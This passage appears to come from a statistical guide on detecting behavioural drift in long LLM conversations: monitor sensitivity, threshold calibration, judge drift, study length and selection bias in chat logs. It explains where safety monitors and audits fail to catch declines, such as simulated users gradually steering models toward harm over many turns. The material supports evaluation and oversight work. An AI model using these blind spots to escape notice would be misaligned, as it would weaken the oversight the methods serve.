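When a decline begins at turn 1, the conversation contains no normal period for comparison, so a more sensitive detector would not help. Saha and Ramdas describe the extreme case, in which the change comes before the first observation. If the reference is unknown, the data look exactly like data from a process that never changed. The reference has to come from outside the conversation, for example from the same questions asked without the history.

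Accuracy also cannot be measured in most live conversations because nobody knows the right answers. Şenol therefore tested three measures that do not need them. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree, stability is how similar the reasoning behind those answers is, and coherence is the absence of contradictions between successive reasoning steps.

| GPT-4o-mini with full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
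|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Coherence fell only slightly and stability rose. Consistency increased over turns 6 to 15 while accuracy halved, and fell only later. A model with the wrong stock level for a warehouse can reason from it clearly and give the same wrong answer every time. A monitor that flags falling stability would have missed the drop in accuracy. Complete data on consistency and stability exist for only one model, so other models could behave differently.

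### An audit with a fixed baseline

The dialogues with a verified summary tested the detectors more fairly, because accuracy in them followed the planned difficulty. The main monitor, CUSUM applied to accuracy, still did badly, detecting 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on coherence gave a signal in 11 of the 18 dialogues with a change for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also gave one in 6 of the 12 dialogues without a change for Llama and 3 for Gemma.

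Smoothing was part of the problem. The monitor needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the planned changes came at turn 34.

Şenol later ran an audit without this delay, applying CUSUM to the raw scores with turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. In artificial data with a drop of 0.5 at turn 31, it raised an alarm by turn 33 in nearly every run, while the original monitor never did. In the real dialogues, CUSUM on accuracy detected 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. CUSUM on coherence detected only 5, 5 and 8, usually later.

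The thresholds came from GPT-4o-mini, so its lack of false alarms on accuracy in 12 stable dialogues is not independent evidence. The same threshold produced false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues with Llama. The audit also cannot detect the collapse under the full history, because most of it happened during the 30 baseline turns.

### The smallest detectable drop

Some of these failures were unavoidable with so little data. Suppose a monitor averages the last W turns of m dialogues, giving n = mW answers, each scored right or wrong. Accuracy is p₀ before the change and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. If the answers are independent, their average has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before the change and σ₁/√n after it, where σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

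For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below the old accuracy:

threshold = p₀ − 1.645σ₀/√n

For an 80% chance of detection, it must also be at least 0.84 standard deviations above the new accuracy:

threshold ≥ p₁ + 0.84σ₁/√n

Combining these gives the smallest detectable drop:

δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁)/√(mW)

With an initial accuracy of 80% and a 20-turn window, Şenol's results are:

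| Dialogues averaged | One check | 67 checks, turns 34 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The last column divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the checks. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 turns, so the true requirement lies between the two columns. For one dialogue, an exact calculation for a single check gives about 27 points instead of 24, because the normal approximation is inaccurate with only 20 answers. The formula also assumes that the whole window comes after the change, so the test reaches this sensitivity only 20 turns after the change.

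Dependence between answers in a dialogue raises the limit further. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect over 20 turns would be 2.9, and the smallest detectable drop for one dialogue would rise from 24 to about 41 points.

In Şenol's simulations, the actual detectors required larger drops than the single-check formula gives. Detecting 80% of changes within 33 turns took a drop of about 50 points with one dialogue, 20 with six and 10 with eighteen. The planned changes in the experiment were only 10 to 30 points.

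Averaging across dialogues is therefore much more promising. It can show that a model tends to get worse around turn 34, but not which user's conversation is going wrong.

### Setting and checking the threshold

A threshold tuned on the test data will look better than it is. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which monitors AI agents, sets its threshold on separate calibration runs in which the agent succeeded. It records the detector's highest value in each run, then chooses a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. For drift, the calibration runs would be conversations known to be stable.

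This method controls the chance of a false alarm over a whole conversation and accounts for dependence between turns, if future conversations resemble the calibration runs. Shuffling the turns of a few stable conversations to create more runs would destroy that dependence and usually make the threshold too low.

The number of calibration runs limits what the analyst can claim. If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% limit on q:

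q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If there are no alarms in 12 runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues' method also needs at least 59 runs for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence.

In Şenol's most encouraging result, CUSUM used averages of six dialogues and detected all three kinds of planned change in both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two stable averages for comparison, and one of Gemma's triggered a false alarm. Even two stable averages without an alarm would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

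Analysts should also check that a detector can raise an alarm at all, by adding an artificial change to stable data of the intended length. Otherwise, they could mistake a broken detector's lack of alarms for stable behaviour. One of Şenol's detectors, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because its code left out part of the formula, though correcting it did not change the conclusions.

In live monitoring, the judge may change instead of the model. Yitao Li's system regularly gives the judge a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A change in the monitored model cannot affect the judge's scores for these answers, so a shift in them must come from the judge. The checks have to be frequent enough to detect a change in the judge before the main monitor raises an alarm. With 200 fixed answers and a check after every five items, the system never attributed a large artificial change in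 the judge to the model in 60 runs on one data set. With 50 answers and a check after every 20 items, it made this error in 48 of 60 runs.

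## Choosing the number of turns and conversations

An analyst should choose the length and number of conversations before the main run. Adding conversations until a result becomes significant produces extra false positives, as repeated checks do in a monitor. A small pilot can supply the estimates needed for this choice, such as how much scores vary from turn to turn.

The right numbers depend on the planned analysis. In the invented example, the violation rate rises from 5% to 14.5% over 20 turns. An 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% level would require the following:

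| Planned analysis of the invented example | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Turn 20 against turn 1, chosen in advance | About 110 |
| Turn 20 against turn 1, as one of 19 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction | About 205 |
| Average slope over 20 turns, if true slopes vary by 0.5 points per turn | About 40 |

The precision of a comparison between two turns depends on the number of conversations, since the turns in between don't improve it. In survival analysis, power depends mostly on the number of first failures. Detecting a doubled hazard takes roughly 65 first failures across the two arms. With hazards of 5% and 10% per turn, this requires about 86 conversations of 20 turns in total, or 205 conversations of five turns. For a monitor, the smallest detectable drop depends on how many turns and conversations it averages.

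### What the length allows a study to claim

A study of eight turns cannot show what happens at turn 50. Suppose a violation rate is 5% at turn 1 and rises by 0.2 percentage points per turn. It will be 6.4% at turn 8, an increase that most studies could not distinguish from a plateau, and 14.8% at turn 50. Dongre and colleagues' eight-turn rewriting task cannot rule out such a slow rise.

Adding turns can also hide early drift if the analysis fits a single slope. If a score falls by one point over the first 20 turns and then stays level, a line fitted to those 20 turns has a slope of −0.053 per turn, but a line fitted to 100 turns has a slope of only −0.005. Şenol's dialogues collapsed within about 20 turns, so a single slope over all 100 would describe them badly. A study of long conversations therefore needs a trend whose slope can change, or separate estimates for early and late turns.

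The length of real conversations is a sensible starting point, and most are short. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ThoughtTrace* that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs, contain a single message and reply, so no drift can occur in them. Their own 2,155 conversations had a median of eight messages, which they report as eight turns but which is about four if a turn means a message and its reply. They recruited the participants and gave them ten minutes per task, which probably affected the length.

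In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted only replies that the user answered, which leaves out the last reply of each conversation and all conversations with only one turn. They found an average of 3.3 such replies per conversation in WildChat and 6.9 in ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. The conversations they kept therefore averaged about 4.3 turns in WildChat and 7.9 in ShareChat.

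Customer service chats are short too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real chats with 1,000 simulated ones. The real chats had a median of three user messages, and about 5% had ten or more, which would be about 50,000 in a million such chats. The simulated chats had a median of six user messages, but the simulator stopped them all at eight, so none was as long as the longest real chats.

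Published tests vary widely in length. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests with two, three, about seven and up to 16 turns. Its own test, in Chinese, has 209 tasks of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses.

Each task is scored on its final reply, so comparing short tasks with long ones would confound length with difficulty. However, Ye and colleagues fixed the correct answers before inserting anywhere from five to more than 40 irrelevant turns, so running the same task with different numbers of inserted turns would isolate the effect of length.

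When companies release new models, they publish system cards that report safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes simulated "extended conversations" about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes simulated users who gradually steer the model towards harm. Neither description gives the number of turns.

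That omission makes the scores hard to interpret. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Even without drift, a model with a constant 2% chance of an inappropriate reply would score 90% with five turns and 67% with 20. OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies, which for the same model would be 98% at either length. Neither score shows whether late replies are worse than early ones.

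The number of conversations also limits these tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of Anthropic's test conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a margin of error of 14 points. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, the test had about 50 conversations, and the model failed in about 20 of them. Twenty failures would give only a rough idea of when in a conversation the risk is highest.

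A newer test of influence operations has ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, so for conclusions about influence operations in general, the number of independent observations is closer to 16 than to 160. Anthropic says its automated audit may miss misbehaviour in very long trajectories, because it may take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving.

### Turns or tokens

Length can also mean the amount of text, measured in tokens. The simulated customers in *Screen Before You Serve* wrote 119 words per message on average, while real ones wrote 26. Eight simulated messages contain about as much text as 37 real ones. In *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025), some conversations reached the model's limit of 8,192 tokens with the first message, while most started with fewer tokens and ended after 15 to 20 interactions.

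Whether to measure conversation length in turns or tokens depends on the suspected cause of drift. If a model copies its own earlier replies, the number of replies may matter most. If an instruction loses influence as text accumulates after it, tokens may matter more. To separate the two, an experiment can compare 20 turns of 1,000 tokens with 40 turns of 500 tokens. Both conversations end at 20,000 tokens, so a difference at the end suggests that the number of turns matters. Comparing a third arm of 20 turns of 500 tokens with the 20 turns of 1,000 tokens shows the effect of more text at the same number of turns.

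Models can read only a limited number of tokens at once. The synthetic chats in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) had on average 144 user messages at 128,000 tokens and 1,067 at one million, or about 900 tokens per turn. At that rate, a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens would reach that limit at around turn 140.

When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software has to end it, drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If the summary leaves out a rule from turn 1, the model may suddenly break that rule. If it leaves out the model's own bad replies, the model may seem to recover. In both cases the history has changed, so the analyst can no longer attribute the result to the conversation's length. Anthropic simulates this summarising, which it calls context compaction, because compaction can change how models act.

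The simplest precaution is to keep the main run below the limit. If real users' conversations go beyond it, the analyst should record the turn at which each summary occurs and analyse the turns before and after it separately. To measure the effect of the summary itself, the analyst can copy a conversation before it reaches the limit, then continue one copy with the full history and the other with the summary.

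### The trade-off for a slope

With a fixed budget of turns, longer conversations mean fewer conversations. For a slope, a short calculation shows the best compromise.

Suppose each of N conversations has T turns, and the analyst fits a straight line to each. A fitted slope differs from the average slope for two reasons. The conversations' true slopes vary, with variance σ_w². Each fitted slope also contains error from the variation of individual scores around the line. If those deviations are independent with variance σ², the variance of this error is

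σ² / Σ(t − t̄)²

For turns 1 to T, the sum in the denominator is T(T² − 1)/12. Adding the two sources of variance and dividing by the number of conversations gives

Var(average slope) = [σ_w² + 12σ²/(T(T² − 1))] / N

Doubling the number of conversations halves the whole expression. Doubling their length divides the second term by about eight but leaves the first unchanged.

A separate, invented example has a budget of 2,000 turns, a residual variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.03 between the true slopes. The last column shows the total amount of earlier text the model would have to reread, at 900 tokens per turn.

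| Conversations × turns | Standard error of the slope | Earlier text reread |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 10 | 0.0081 | 8 million tokens |
| 100 × 20 | 0.0049 | 17 million tokens |
| 67 × 30 | 0.0045 | 26 million tokens |
| 50 × 40 | 0.0047 | 35 million tokens |
| 20 × 100 | 0.0068 | 89 million tokens |

Ten turns are too few to measure each slope well, and 20 conversations are too few to average out the differences between them. The best length is approximately

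T = (24σ²/σ_w²)^(1/3)

which is 30 turns here. The exact choice matters little, since the standard error at 20 or 40 turns is less than 10% above the minimum. With 67 conversations of 30 turns, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average slope of 0.013 points per turn.

The design with 20 conversations of 100 turns would probably miss the early one-point fall described above, because the slope over 100 turns is −0.005, smaller in magnitude than the standard error of 0.0068. The design with 100 conversations of 20 turns would detect the fall easily, because the slope would be more than ten times the standard error.

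Later turns also take more computation because the model rereads the history before each reply, so total rereading grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Ye and colleagues also say the cost of long dialogues limited how many models and tasks they could test. If rereading were the only cost, the best length in this example would fall from 30 turns to about 18. Caching can make rereading cheaper, which moves the best length back towards 30. A high fixed cost per conversation, such as paying someone to write each script, favours longer conversations.

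Strong carry-over between turns also favours longer conversations. Schessl notes that a 30-turn conversation with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 has an effective sample size of only about 3.3 when estimating an average. When estimating a slope in a long conversation, the same autocorrelation multiplies the second term of the formula by up to nine. The best length in the example then roughly doubles, to about 60 turns.

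When scoring is the main expense, for example because people have to label the replies, the analyst can run every turn but score only some of them. With 20 turns, the first three and last three provide 66% of the information about a straight-line slope for 30% of the scoring. Those six turns cannot show a bend or a temporary rise in the middle, so it is worth scoring a few middle turns as well.

### What to learn from the pilot

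The formula requires two variances, and the variance between slopes is the harder one to estimate. The analyst has to subtract the part due to noise from the variance of the fitted slopes. In the example, the true variance between slopes is 0.0009. A pilot with 20 conversations of 20 turns would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.0008, so an estimate close to zero would be common. If the analyst used that estimate, the formula would give a design with a few extremely long conversations.

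Splitting the same 400 turns into ten conversations of 40 turns reduces the standard error to about 0.0005. A pilot with fewer, longer conversations is therefore more useful here, even if the main run will use shorter ones. It can also reveal a late decline, a context limit or a score that soon reaches the bottom of its scale. The estimate will still be rough, so it is sensible to calculate the design for several plausible values. Doubling the standard deviation between slopes shortens the best length by only 37%.

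For yes-or-no scores, the pilot should also provide estimates of the violation rate at the start of a conversation and the correlation between scores within a conversation. If violations are very rare, even a good design for estimating a slope may produce too few of them to analyse.

### Long conversations in real logs

The analyst chooses the conversation length in an experiment, but in logs of real use, people decide when to stop. The logged conversations that reach turn 20 may therefore differ from shorter ones in their users and topics.

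Suppose half of all conversations are quick factual questions, which have a violation rate of 2% and end after five turns. The other half are role-play, which have a violation rate of 10% and last 20 turns. The average violation rate will be 6% up to turn 5 and 10% from turn 6. A graph of the average would show a sharp rise even though the rate stayed constant within each conversation.

The data from Biswas and Lin could produce a similar effect. Among replies that contained something to check, users questioned or disputed 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. ShareChat's conversations are longer on average, so it probably supplies a larger share of the data at later turns. The pooled rate would then rise from about 28% towards 30%, even if the rate within each dataset stayed constant.

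Biswas and Lin also found that users' questioning seemed to persist from one turn to the next, but this effect was much weaker once they accounted for some conversations having more questioning throughout.

Users' requests also change over a conversation. Jin and colleagues found that 57% of user messages extended or built on an earlier task, and that such messages became more common later on. Ye and colleagues chose not to use raw logs as their test, partly because it is hard to separate the causes of a failure in raw logs.

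Schessl's conversations ranged from 11 to 507 turns, so in a pooled analysis the longest had as much weight as 46 of the shortest. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* found that some real conversations included pauses of several days between messages, long enough for the provider to change the model.

Running every conversation to a fixed length removes this selection if the conversation continues whatever the model writes, but some tasks end once the model solves them. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), Gemini 2.5 took an average of 5.37 turns to find a secret word, out of a maximum of 40. The few games still running at turn 20 would be the hardest for that model, and a different set would remain with another model. Giving the model a new word after each success would keep every conversation going.

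With existing logs, the analyst can select only conversations of at least 20 turns and compare their early turns with their late ones. This removes differences between short and long conversations, but the result applies only to long ones. The selection can also create false drift. If users always left after a violation in the first five turns, the selected conversations would have no violations in those turns, and a constant violation rate would look like a rise from zero.

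Weighting can correct for users who leave. The analyst estimates each conversation's chance of continuing from what has happened so far, and weights the conversation by the inverse of that chance. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain a violation by turn 10. The users in half of these 20 then leave, and all the others stay. At turn 11, the violation rate would be 40% in conversations with an earlier violation and 5% in the rest.

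| Violation rate at turn 11 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody had left | (20 × 40% + 80 × 5%) / 100 | 12.0% |
| Remaining conversations, unweighted | (10 × 40% + 80 × 5%) / 90 | 8.9% |
| Remaining conversations, weighted | (10 × 2 × 40% + 80 × 5%) / 100 | 12.0% |

Weighting requires data that explain why users leave, and it becomes unstable at late turns. A conversation with a 2% chance of reaching turn 50 would count 50 times, so a single violation in it could change the estimate a lot. If some kinds of conversation never reach turn 50, weighting can't show how the model would have behaved in them at that turn, and the analyst would have to run those conversations as an experiment.
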